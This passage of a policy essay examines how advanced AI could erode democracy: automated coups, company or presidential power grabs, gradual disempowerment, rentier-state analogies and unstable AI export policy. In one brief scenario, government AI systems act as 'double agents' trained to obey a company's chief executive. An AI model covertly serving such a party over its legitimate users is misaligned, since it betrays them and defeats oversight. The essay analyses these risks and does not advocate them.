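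Ruling a country after a coup takes many more people than seizing its capital. Davidson cites a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular across society that it eventually handed power back. Soldiers can hold a parliament building, but they can't run hospitals, ports and power stations. A president who had automated one brigade might seize the capital and then face a general strike, with most of the human army still undecided about whether to support the coup.

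To remove that second check, a ruler would have to automate much of the economy, including physical work, as well as the government. Forethought cites a rough 2025 estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 with mass production, although robots would still have to become much more capable to match people at every task. The check on seizing power could therefore fail years before the check on keeping it. But in a rapid intelligence explosion the interval might be short, and strikers would have to act while the ruler still needed them.

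Automation can also proceed unevenly. A country could automate its tax office and factories but keep human soldiers around the capital. It would be less exposed to a coup than a country whose only automation was one robot brigade, though its citizens would have less power to resist if a coup succeeded.

### The odds for presidents and companies

In the November 2026 post *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous writer nonplus estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI reliably does what its controllers intend.

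Most of the 23% involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes in which company leaders act alone add up to only about 8%. In nonplus's view, this is mainly because a company's own government could notice the company's growing power and step in.

Nonplus warns that the ranges are wide and that the numbers combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. The post also appeared in Forethought's newsletter, so it isn't much of an independent check on the institute's coup report. The 23% includes a victory by a foreign autocracy and leaves out an America under a ruling party of several thousand people, which would be undemocratic but exceed the cut-off of 25. It therefore isn't the chance that a dominant United States would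 stop being a democracy. It also assumes that superintelligence arrives this century with alignment solved. Someone who gave that a 60% chance would get about 14%, plus whatever risk they saw in the other cases. The ranking of the routes is probably more useful than the numbers.

Ajeya Cotra, a longtime writer on AI forecasting, takes the danger from companies more seriously in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026). Her premise is that people will increasingly need AI to protect them from AI, much as the police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Software companies already need it to find and fix security flaws fast enough. She considers this dependence tolerable while several companies have similar systems, and notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of each other for the past couple of years.

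A lead of a few months could matter much more once AI greatly speeds up AI research. If research went ten times as fast, a three-month lead would be worth two and a half years of progress at the old pace. Cotra thinks there is a good chance that the leading company would then have AI so much better than everyone else's that no other system could defend against it. The police and the armed forces would have to rely on that company. If it had trained its AI to obey the chief executive, the government's AI systems would in effect be double agents. Alternatively, the company could keep its best AI to itself and develop weapons that threatened the US military. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours about a similar future, in which the executives of one company come to dominate the United States and then the world.

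Sam Altman reportedly described to OpenAI's staff a future in which one developer gains overwhelming economic power and uses it to "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on. He called that outcome terrible and told them that OpenAI couldn't let itself fall behind its competitors, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026), which relays a report by The Information.

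Whether a company could overpower its government depends a lot on timing. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes OpenAI researchers who think it plausible that private spending on advanced AI now exceeds the military research budget of nearly every country. But a government can locate a company's data centres, cut off their electricity and arrest its executives, so if it understood what was happening, it could act while its own forces were still stronger. Officials might find out too late if one company made the decisive leap in only a few months and they depended on that company's AI for information about how capable it was. Nonplus relies on the government noticing in time, and Cotra gives reasons to think it might not. She would like companies to sell any model they use internally, which would reduce the chance of such a surprise.

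A reader named Linch commented on Cotra's essay that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely, with the executive branch deciding when companies release their models and whose goals those models serve. That would stop a company from taking over the government, but it would also give the president the kind of control that an executive coup requires. A president might not need to nationalise anything to get that control, because a willing company already has the systems and the president can shield it from the officials who would otherwise investigate it.

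## The view that elections would continue but decide less and less

A democracy could fade without a coup. Elections could take place on schedule, with real campaigns and honest counts, while the results changed less and less of what the government did. One argument for expecting this is that citizens lose their leverage because the state no longer needs their work, taxes or military service. A separate argument is that the executive can do more because AI ends the shortage of staff that has always limited presidents. Either could happen alone, so a president might become overwhelmingly powerful while everyone still had a job, or jobs might disappear while the president stayed weak and a few companies became very powerful.

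### How citizens could lose their leverage

Governments listen to citizens partly because citizens can vote them out. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the state's need for its citizens, which Amodei thinks AI could remove, may be a less visible but more important reason. States depend on most people paying taxes and following the rules willingly, because no state can force everyone all the time. States also built schools to get skilled workers, and often extended political rights to get motivated soldiers.

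If AI gradually took over most work, income would move from workers to whoever owns the AI, and the government would collect more of its revenue from AI companies and less from wages. Spending on schools would no longer pay for itself by producing better workers. Strikes would do little damage, and fewer police officers and soldiers would be left to refuse an order. Citizens could still vote, but a government that ignored them or took away some of their rights would face much weaker consequences.

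Kulveit and colleagues imagine that life might look good at this point, with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. Politicians would still formally make the decisions, but they would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Nobody has to plan this. Companies automate to keep up with competitors, and governments automate because AI is cheaper than officials, easier to control and useful against foreign rivals. A dominant state would have less to fear from rivals, but it would still want to save money and keep control.

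Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a more economic version of the argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They think states and companies invest in ordinary people because those people bring in taxes or profits, or because they could threaten their hold on power. AI that replaces labour removes the first reason. Parents might still want human teachers, for example, but the government would have no financial reason to fund schools. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. The United States is far from the Saudi figure, since individual income and payroll taxes made up more than four-fifths of federal revenue in 2024.

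Replacing workers could also leave the government short of money. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models countries that tax labour more heavily than capital, as most rich countries do. In its main scenario, automation raises output by 12% but shifts income to capital, so the country probably has to cut public services as a share of spending, raise taxes or charge fees. The model assumes that everyone keeps a job, so it likely understates the problem. A government in this position would have to get new revenue from the owners of AI, who might expect something in return.

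Retired Americans are a good reason to doubt that leverage beyond the vote matters so much. Most of them don't work and won't ever serve in the army, yet politicians in both parties are afraid to cut their pensions, because they vote. But no country has ever had an electorate made up entirely of pensioners. The government still needs everyone else, and a president who stopped respecting elections would have to face the workers too.

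### Richer voters and fewer decisions

On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Forethought's Rose Hadshar described what this might look like in the United States. Elections continue, but small groups inside the parties choose the candidates with help from AI systems, which technology companies run and which are biased toward candidates those companies like. Nobody has a job, so the candidates compete to offer the best state benefits. Voters accept this arrangement because they are getting richer. A few oligarchs settle foreign policy, decide what to invest in and shape what people hear and believe.

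In this view, elections still decide how large the benefits are, and voters might guard that power fiercely, but elections decide nothing else of importance. The decline would be hard to notice because nobody stuffs ballot boxes or jails the opposition, and incomes go up.

Hadshar argues that labour is unusually hard to take away from people. A government can seize shares, savings and benefits, but even if it locks up a worker, it can't take their ability to work and use it without them. AI would also make it much easier to turn money into work. A billionaire who wants ten thousand skilled people today has to find them, persuade them and get them to cooperate. With AI, the billionaire could buy more computing power instead, so wealth would turn into political power more quickly than it does now.

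The least convincing step in the argument is that oligarchs would choose the candidates. American voters pick most nominees in primaries, a power that party leaders largely lost in the 1970s. Oligarchs would have to take that power from voters or sway the primaries through money and media. People with no jobs and plenty of money would also have more time for politics, and might take more interest in foreign policy.

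Several familiar problems could make it easier to sideline them, though. AI could widen inequality, flood the news with fakes and tailored propaganda, split elites by making some of them far richer than others, develop too fast for regulators, and deepen polarisation through feeds that reward outrage. Regulators who can't keep up suggest a weak government, which fits Hadshar's oligarchs much better than it fits an all-powerful president. But a government too weak to control AI companies could still have a firm hold over everyone else.

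### Presidents with enough staff

*Presidential Control and Administrative Capacity* (Bednar, 2025) divides a president's power over policy into control, the ability to set an agency's agenda and direct its people, and capacity, a well-managed team with the expertise to carry out that agenda. Presidents often lack both. Harry Truman joked that Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would give orders from the Oval Office and nothing would happen.

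The unitary executive theory holds that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore control the whole executive branch. The Supreme Court has become increasingly sympathetic to the theory. In practice, though, nobody can supervise nearly three million employees in 400 agencies, and even a very studious president has time for perhaps twenty or thirty issues. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department, argues that AI could change this.

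Rozenshtein describes how an AI model could supply presidential opinions on matters the president may never have thought about, such as wetlands permits or organic labels. Its developers would train it on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, and agencies would run every memo and recommendation past it. Someone would occasionally check a few of its answers with the president and correct the model.

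This would give a president control. Rozenshtein also lists four ways in which AI would widen what a president can do:

- *Emergencies.* Frequent AI-enabled attacks could justify emergency powers that never lapse. More than 40 national emergencies were already in force in 2025.
- *Enforcement.* Agencies could detect and pursue every violation of a law.
- *Persuasion.* The First Amendment doesn't restrict the government's own speech, so the White House could send each voter a different account of the same scandal.
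- *Secrecy.* Classification could hide military AI systems that even their designers can't fully explain, and a cyber operation might be over before Congress, or even the president, heard about it.

Enforcement is the clearest example of how voters could lose influence without any change in the law. Congress set harsh penalties for many offences assuming that prosecutors would have time only for serious cases. If an AI system found everyone who had overstayed a visa and started proceedings against all of them, the law would be far more severe in practice than Congress intended. The president could say, with some justification, that the government was only enforcing the law.

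There is decent evidence that officials slow presidents down. *Personnel is Policy* (Bellodi, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) found that agencies often put career officials who disagree with the president's politics in charge of important new regulations. Those regulations take longer, are wordier, draw more public criticism and are more likely to end up in court. Agency leaders often have to choose between a loyal official and an expert one, and they tend to choose the expert. An AI model could be both, so leaders might no longer have to choose. The study doesn't show that the delays protect anyone, and some may hold up policies that voters wanted.

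A stronger executive might make presidential elections matter more than ever, while congressional elections, statutes and court rulings mattered less in the four years between them. Rozenshtein considers the argument that a bureaucracy that copied the president's preferences would be more democratic, since only the president and vice president win a national vote. He rejects it, but it has some force. The greater risk is to the next presidential election, because the incumbent would go into it with better surveillance, stricter enforcement and more persuasive propaganda, which no challenger could match.

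None of this requires superintelligence, and Rozenshtein thinks today's tools could do most of it. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), set up to cut federal spending and staff, used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort replies to an email that offered federal employees a way to resign. By April 2026 agencies had reported 3,611 uses of AI, about half of them deployed or in pilot, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* (2026). That total may overstate AI's role, because a tool that transcribes meetings counts the same as one that picks people to investigate. Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, which Rozenshtein wrote with Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter in 2026, concedes that AI has not yet transformed how the executive branch works.

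The three add that an AI system built to keep secrets wouldn't expose abuses the way insiders exposed the My Lai massacre and the mistreatment of prisoners at Abu Ghraib. Engineers could design one to report abuses to Congress, but somebody would have to require it. Rozenshtein suggests that Congress approve powerful systems before agencies use them, and that emergencies expire after 30 or 60 days unless renewed. Presidents can veto such laws, and he observes that both parties like presidential power when they have it. A new president would inherit a working system even after campaigning against it.

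### What oil states show

No state yet gets most of its revenue from AI, but several get most of it from oil. Political scientists call these rentier states, because they live on rent, meaning income from owning something scarce. They don't have to tax their citizens much, and the theory is that people who pay little tax have less reason to demand a say in government and less power to insist on one. The ruler can also use the oil money to buy off most of the opposition with benefits or suppress it with security forces.

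The political scientist Michael Ross (2015) concludes in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* that oil helps autocracies last. Between 1960 and 2008, no country with more oil and gas income than Mexico made a successful transition to democracy. Ross cites a statistical review of 246 estimates from 29 studies, which found that oil had a robust negative effect on democracy. Other minerals and farm products show no consistent effect.

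Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo reached the opposite conclusion in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They objected to studies that compared oil states with other states over a few decades. Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil, and some old feature of Saudi society might explain both why its economy relies on oil and why it has a king. Haber and Menaldo therefore collected data going back to 1800 and compared each country with itself. In its simplest form, a model of this kind looks like this:

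democracy score = country effect + year effect + β × resource income + error

The country effect controls for everything about a country that stays the same over time, and the year effect controls for worldwide changes such as the spread of democracy after the Cold War. If resources harm democracy, β should be negative. Haber and Menaldo found no evidence that it was.

Andersen and Ross (2012), in *The Big Oil Change*, reexamined the same data and models and accepted that the result might be correct for the years before the 1970s, but they found a pronounced curse from about 1980. Their explanation is that foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries until governments took control in the 1970s. Ross also responds to the concern that bad governments might simply pump more oil. He argues that companies avoid investing in unstable autocracies, so those countries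 look poorer in oil than they are, which should make a curse harder to detect rather than create a false one.

Venezuela fits this account fairly well. It was a major oil exporter by the late 1920s and still became a democracy in 1958. The government nationalised the industry in 1976, and Hugo Chávez, an elected president, began to weaken the country's checks and balances in 1999. But a lot else happened there over those years, and political scientists still disagree about the general pattern. Benjamin Smith and David Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* reports large differences between regions and substantial evidence against any political curse.

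If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters a great deal who collects the profits from AI. American companies collect them now, so the government isn't a rentier. It would become more like one if it taxed AI heavily or took over the leading companies, and many people want it to do one or the other so it can share the proceeds.

The evidence also applies much better to China than to the United States. Ross found that oil keeps autocracies in power, and a Chinese government with a huge income from AI would have even less need to share power than it has today. This doesn't imply that a new source of income would bring down an old democracy. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

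Norway is the usual example of a democracy that survived a large income from oil. It had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with honest officials, working courts and an inquisitive press, and it found its great oil fields only in 1969. Those institutions decided what happened to the money, most of which went into a public fund now worth more than $300,000 per person. The United States is a similar case, with old institutions and more oil production per person than Nigeria. But the Norwegian state still depends on its citizens. About 70% of its revenue comes from sources other than oil, and people still run its ministries, hospitals and army. Norway's experience therefore doesn't show that a democracy could survive if the state didn't need its citizens at all.

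Oman and Equatorial Guinea show how differently rulers can treat people whose taxes they don't need. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of the two countries. Each had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person from 1995 to 2014, and each had been under one autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to fear of revolt, and Oman's sultan had come to power during a rebellion. A ruler who is generous out of fear could stop once the fear has gone. Drago and Laine doubt that fear of revolt would help people under an autocrat with advanced AI, who could spot a rebellion early and put it down with drones.

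### Why democracy spread and lasted

Oil mainly tests whether governments need taxpayers. *Tearing at the Seams?* (Moritz von Knebel, 2026), a paper for the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI's conference, covers a wider range of reasons for democracy. It examines what large-scale automation would mean for three theories of why democracies arose and three of why they survived.

One theory is that democracy spread because growth made societies more equal, so the rich had less to fear from poor voters. The rich could also move their capital abroad if taxes became too high. Von Knebel expects AI to bring growth but possibly more inequality, with wealth tied up in assets that are hard to move, such as computing power. The owners of those assets would then see democracy as a greater threat to their wealth. It is unclear how hard AI capital would be to move, since a data centre has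 to stay where it is but someone can copy a model's weights to another country in a few hours.

According to another theory, rulers extended the vote for the sake of security. Von Knebel finds little evidence that they did so out of fear of armed citizens, but better evidence that they did so because they needed large armies, since European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. Drones would reduce the need for soldiers, and surveillance would make revolts easier to prevent. If cheap autonomous weapons spread widely, rulers might have to placate the public again, though the public would be considerably less safe. The remaining theory is that industry needed educated workers, who could then bargain for rights. AI companies still compete hard for talent, but they need only a small number of specialists.

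Theories of why democracies survive focus on how well they perform. Democracies seem to grow faster, and von Knebel cites a study in which GDP per person rose by about 20% after a country democratised. The evidence that they innovate more is mixed, and once AI did most of the innovating, there would be no obvious reason for democracies to be better at it. They have also tended to win wars, thanks to motivated soldiers, better technology and more care about which wars to start. Automation threatens the advantage in soldiers and technology. The care comes from open debate and leaders' fear of losing elections, so it could last as long as the elections did. Democracies have also been better at handling information. Soviet planners could never process enough of it to run an economy from the centre, but AI might let a future autocracy do so. Von Knebel thinks this advantage is the most likely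 to disappear.

The paper finds cause for concern under all six theories, and considers extreme inequality and automated armies the two most plausible routes to autocracy. It admits that modern democracy is too recent to provide many cases.

These theories are better at explaining why elites gave people the vote than at predicting whether elites would take it back. The United States ended the draft in 1973 and France had phased out conscription by 2001, and nobody lost the vote in either country. Once people have rights, they defend them, as do their parties and courts. But both countries still needed workers and taxpayers, and full automation would remove the need for soldiers, workers and taxpayers at about the same time.

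Dominance would also make the theories of survival matter less, because they depend on democracies having to compete with autocracies. A democracy that already dominated the world wouldn't have to worry about a better-organised rival, and if it became an autocracy and governed badly, no rival could punish it.

### Sharing the income while votes still count

While voters still have leverage, they could use it to secure a share of AI income. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes doing this with a tax on tokens, the small chunks of text or other data that AI models process. The paper overstates its comparison with oil by describing most Saudis and Omanis as living in abject poverty, but it sensibly argues that governments should pass such a tax while they still have a reason to care. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) covers several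 alternatives, including a public investment fund that pays out its returns and a plan to give every citizen a stake in the economy's capital. It also notes that companies can avoid corporate income tax by shifting their profits.

The difficulty is that a later legislature can repeal what an earlier one passed. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. The state constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend, and in 2016, after oil prices collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend. The state's Supreme Court upheld the veto. In 2018 Alaskans elected a governor who had promised full payments, but the legislature has not gone back to the old formula. Alaskan voters had all their usual powers throughout, whereas people whose government no longer needed them would be in a weaker position to object.

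Shares that people already own would be harder to take away than a yearly payment, because courts protect property and the owners would notice the loss. A payment that reached every voter would also have many defenders as long as elections were fair. Such a law could therefore last a long time, perhaps long enough for people to come to rely on it.

Kulveit and colleagues see a danger in that reliance. A government funded by its citizens' taxes has to keep them productive and reasonably willing to pay. If it instead collects the income from AI and hands it out, the citizens depend on the government, which could threaten to cut off their money. Sharing the income more widely would prevent poverty but would do little to stop a small group from deciding everything else, as with Hadshar's voters, who are rich but have no say in foreign policy.

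## The view that elections would keep reversing what the dominant state does

Elections might also continue to decide how the dominant state uses its AI. Successive governments with different aims could then each undo what the last one had done. A president might promise smaller countries access to the best AI if they didn't build their own, and the next president might cut them off. Governments could likewise keep adding and repealing safety rules for the country's own AI companies.

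This view is reassuring about democracy at home, since it assumes that incumbents sometimes lose and then leave, but it is much less reassuring for anyone who has to rely on the dominant state's promises. Suppose, for illustration, that a promise has an 80% chance of surviving each presidential term. The chance that it is still in force after seven terms, or 28 years, is 0.8⁷, or about 21%.

### The American record since 2023

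On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI. According to The Conference Board's *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order*, it required developers to share information about the safety of their models with the government, required agencies to study the risks of AI, and included protections for workers and consumers. The reporting duty rested on the Defense Production Act, so Congress never voted on it. According to *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025), Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Three days later a second White House order required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's. An advocate for AI regulation quoted by Government Technology said agencies had already frozen their work on AI policy.

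The "diffusion rule" was even shorter-lived. Biden's Commerce Department issued it in January 2025, a few days before he left office. It sorted countries into tiers, required licences for exporting advanced AI chips, and for the first time controlled the export of the most advanced models' weights. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but on 13 May the department announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, said in a press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), that the rule would have stifled innovation and downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status".

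A press release had in effect suspended the rule, but it was still legally in force. A year later GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by Congress's auditors, found that Commerce had taken none of the steps needed to repeal it. The auditors also decided that the refusal to enforce it was itself a rule, which the department should have sent to Congress for review.

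This also left companies unsure about older rules. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to the foreign branches of Chinese companies. The diffusion rule had moved that requirement to a different part of the regulations, and companies asked whether it had disappeared with the rest of the rule (Holland & Knight, 2026). On 31 May 2026, more than a year after the press release, BIS confirmed that the requirement still applied.

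Since then the Trump administration has also reversed some of its own policies. In September 2025 BIS extended its export restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms they owned, and in November BIS (2025) suspended the change for a year as part of a trade truce with China. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to sell China the Nvidia H200, a powerful AI chip. BIS had refused such sales by default, and now it would consider each one. Sellers had to show that American customers wouldn't face delays and that shipments to China and Macau would be no more than half of those to American customers.

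Policy tightened again on 19 November 2026, about two weeks after the midterm elections. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply data centres that rent large amounts of computing power, roughly that of 760 H200s or more, to Chinese companies. Existing data centres have 90 days to get a licence to keep serving these customers. The new rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and it formally repeals most of the diffusion rule, eighteen months after the government stopped enforcing it. All five countries were in the diffusion rule's second tier, so the administration brought back a small part of what it had condemned.

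American AI policy appears unstable, but elections explain only some of the instability. A change of party ended Biden's order and the diffusion rule. The administration that ended them then loosened chip export controls in January 2026 and tightened them in November. In June 2026 it asked developers to voluntarily give the government early access to their models, which partly revived the purpose of the reporting duty it had abolished. A policy promise might therefore not last even one term.

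The aim has changed much less than the rules. Biden's officials justified the diffusion rule on national security grounds, Trump's said withdrawing it would "maintain global AI dominance", and both wanted to limit what China could do with American chips. Morrison Foerster's lawyers describe the controls as expanding since October 2022, though "in fits and starts". Another country could have predicted fairly well that the United States would try to stay ahead of China, but would have had much more trouble predicting whether it could buy chips the following year.

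### Reversal as a way of correcting mistakes

The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order, and Trump repealed it after the party won. Elections are supposed to work like this. The political scientist Adam Przeworski starts his defence of democracy from the philosopher Karl Popper's claim that only democracy lets citizens get rid of governments without bloodshed. Voters who remove a government can also end its policies, which is the kind of error correction Aschenbrenner values in democracy.

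In an interview with the European Center for Populism Studies, Professor Przeworski points to recent elections in Poland and Brazil as examples of self-correction. Polish voters in 2023 ended eight years of government by Law and Justice, a party that had brought much of the judiciary under its influence. Brazilians voted out Jair Bolsonaro in 2022. If an American president began to misuse AI dominance, people would be very glad that voters could end the policy after four years.

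But a reversal corrects a mistake only if somebody has learned something. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day, and his officials abandoned the diffusion rule two days before companies had to comply with it. Neither decision was necessarily wrong, but both changed policy before anyone could see its results. The restrictions of November 2026 look more like error correction, because BIS justified the new licences for the five countries by citing the risk that buyers there were diverting chips to China.

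Some decisions can't be reversed. A new government can stop chip sales to China, but it can't get back the chips already there, make a published model secret again, or undo a war. If each government had a 10% chance of taking some irreversible step, the chance that at least one of seven would do so is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. Turnover doesn't average these decisions out, because a single government is enough to make them.

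### Do new leaders change foreign policy?

Political scientists have tested whether democracies change their foreign policy as often as their elections suggest. In *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (2022), Leeds and Mattes expected a new leader to change foreign policy mainly when that leader depended on different supporters, for example when a party backed by unions replaced one backed by business. They also expected such changes in support to alter policy less in democracies than in autocracies. They first studied the question using United Nations votes, in *Leadership Turnover and Foreign Policy Change* (2015), an article with Royce Carroll.

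The book covers every country with more than 500,000 people from 1919 to 2018. Leeds and Mattes examine whether countries broke off military alliances, how their votes in the UN General Assembly shifted from year to year, whether they ended economic sanctions, and how much imports between pairs of countries changed. They chose these because leaders have more freedom in some than in others. A leader can usually decide alone how to vote at the UN, but an alliance often needs the legislature's approval and binds the country under international law. Trade has obvious winners and losers at home, so it gets much more attention from voters.

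Leaders with new supporters did bring more change in all four areas, although for sanctions this appeared only when the researchers excluded the United States, which uses them unusually steadily. In alliances, UN votes and sanctions, democracies were at least as stable as autocracies and often more so. In trade, democracies also became more likely to change course when a leader with different supporters took over. Smith (2016), in *Leader Turnover, Institutions, and Voting at the UN General Assembly*, similarly found that a new leader shifted a country's votes most in non-democracies where the ruler depended on few people.

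Mattes (2023), in *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed*, gives two reasons why foreign policy in democracies tends to stay consistent when leaders change. First, democratic leaders need so many supporters that a new leader will probably share some with the old one. If two leaders each need 60% of voters, at least 20% of voters must have supported both. Two dictators who each need 5% of the population might share none. Second, legislatures, courts and officials can block changes. Trump often criticized NATO in his first term, but Congress voted overwhelmingly to support it and the United States stayed in. Congress also stopped him from lifting sanctions on Russia. In South Africa, judges ruled that the government couldn't leave the International Criminal Court without parliament's approval, and the country is still a member.

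This is good evidence against the idea that every election remakes a democracy's foreign policy. Its relevance to AI is less clear, because chip exports belong to trade, the one area where democracies were not steadier. Chip exports create clear winners and losers, such as Nvidia and the companies competing with its Chinese customers. BIS can also change the rules without a vote in Congress. An alliance that shared AI systems under a treaty would be more like the alliances in the study, and would probably last longer.

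The two explanations could also fail. Mattes worries that polarisation leaves few voters in the middle for both parties to win over, and that a new government might undo a policy just because the other side had made it. In a country split exactly in half, two successive winning coalitions could have no voters in common. She also expects democratic backsliding to make foreign policy less stable, because it weakens the people who can block a change. AI could weaken them without any backsliding, by replacing the officials who slow presidents down. The data stop in 2018 and include no country that could ignore every other country's reaction. A dominant state could ignore them, so only its domestic politics would hold it to its promises.

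### Why losers accept elections

All of this assumes that the losing side leaves office, which has historically been rare. Przeworski (2024), in *Democracy*, counts 555 elections since the Second World War after which power changed hands, but also 320 coups. He also counts 68 countries, including China and Russia, where power has never passed from one party to another through an election.

In *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, Przeworski explains peaceful turnover without assuming that anyone is committed to democracy. In his example, a coin toss decides who governs. The loser could rebel, and the winner could refuse to toss the coin again. But if fighting would do them serious harm and the loser has a decent chance of winning later, both may prefer to keep accepting the toss. Losers accept defeat because it is temporary and limited. Winners limit what they take because taking too much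 would make rebellion worthwhile for the losers.

His own condition compares the value of democracy with the value of conflict for both sides. A simplified version for an incumbent who has just lost is that the incumbent leaves if

δpW ≥ qW − C

W is the value of holding office, and p is the chance of winning it back. The discount factor δ is less than 1 because people care less about the future than the present. The left side is therefore the value the incumbent can expect from leaving and trying again. On the right, q is the chance that refusing to leave succeeds, and C is the harm from the attempt, in bloodshed, sanctions or the risk of prison.

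The numbers below are only illustrative. They all use δ = 0.9.

| Situation | W | p | q | C | Value of leaving | Value of defying | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stakes | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20 | 45 | 30 | Leaves |
| AI dominance makes office ten times as valuable | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20 | 450 | 480 | Stays |
| High stakes, but defiance costs more | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 60 | 450 | 440 | Leaves |
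| High stakes, but defiance is less likely to work | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 20 | 450 | 430 | Leaves |
| Ordinary stakes, with an obedient robot army | 100 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 20 | 45 | 70 | Stays |
| Ordinary stakes, with little hope of returning | 100 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 20 | 18 | 30 | Stays |

Raising the value of office, W, from 100 to 1,000 changes the incumbent's decision even though the chance of success and the penalty, C, stay the same. Rearranging the condition shows that the incumbent leaves if C is at least (q − δp)W. In the first two rows q − δp is 0.05, so a penalty of 20 deters the incumbent only while W is 400 or less. But if q is no higher than δp, which is 0.45 here, the incumbent leaves however valuable the office becomes. Limiting the chance that defiance succeeds therefore works at any stakes, whereas a fixed penalty stops working once the stakes are high enough.

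The model probably exaggerates the effect of high stakes, because the opposition would also fight harder for an office worth 1,000, which would raise C. It also leaves out duty and the fear of what happens after leaving office. LSE's *Peaceful transitions of power have been rare in modern states* reports that when Przeworski told a Polish communist reformer that the regime would lose a competitive election, the reformer replied that what mattered was "what we would lose". Leaving would be worth less to an incumbent who expected to go to prison. If it were worth 20 less, the incumbent in the table's first row would get 25 from leaving and 30 from defying, and would stay.

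American presidents in their second term are an awkward case, because the Constitution bars them from winning again. For them personally p is zero, so in the model they leave only if C is at least qW. They have always left, perhaps because they cared about their party's future, because they felt a duty to go, and because nobody would have obeyed them if they had tried to stay. An army of obedient machines would remove the last reason.

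Przeworski adds that when people are about equally strong, the side with more votes would probably win a fight, so counting votes shows both sides the likely winner without anyone having to fight. He notes that vote counts stop showing this once war becomes professional and technical. A president with an automated army could lose an election by twenty million votes and still expect to win the fight.

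According to an LSE analysis of about 3,000 elections since 1788, once a government has lost an election and left office, later incumbents are much more likely to lose and to leave office when they do. Przeworski thinks the parties learn that not much is at stake and that they can win again. Politicians in the United States have had many chances to learn this, since the presidency has changed parties 23 times. AI dominance could make the lesson out of date by putting much more at stake. A party that believed its opponents would use AI to entrench themselves permanently would have little reason to expect to win again.

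Przeworski isn't sure that his theory still fits the United States. In *Two days in Adam Przeworski's Diary* (February 2025), he wrote that elections keep the peace only when governments are moderate and can be removed, and that he could find no precedent for an elected government attempting changes as large as Trump's. He said that neither his theory nor his statistics equipped him to understand what was happening.

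Reversal seems useful because a party can accept losing an election more easily if it can later repeal what the winners do. If AI dominance let one government settle the country's future for good, parties would have more reason to fight over the election before that than over an ordinary one.

### What could make promises last

Other countries still need promises they can rely on. Mattes points out that cooperation takes money and effort at the start, for example to train troops together or buy different weapons, and that a country will accept this only if it expects the benefits to continue. Under AI dominance, the initial sacrifice could be much larger. A country that gave up its own AI programme in exchange for access to America's might never be able to catch up if a later president withdrew that access.

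The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that a state that is becoming stronger can't credibly promise not to use its strength later, so a rival may prefer to fight while it still can. If China's leaders thought any American promise would last only until the next election, they would have more reason to sabotage an American project before it produced dominance, even if they trusted the current president.

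Congress could put the promise in a statute, which would be harder to undo than an executive order but would still need a president willing to enforce it. In 2024 Congress passed a law to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously in January 2025. Three days later, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and he kept extending the delay for about a year while he arranged a sale. A statute on AI would last longer if it gave companies or states the right to sue when the government ignored it.

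Treaties have a similar weakness. The Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty but doesn't say who can end one. President Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan without asking the Senate, and in 1979 the Supreme Court declined to stop him. Congress has tried to close this gap for NATO with a 2023 law that forbids a president to withdraw without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. But a president could still stay in the alliance and do nothing if an ally were attacked.

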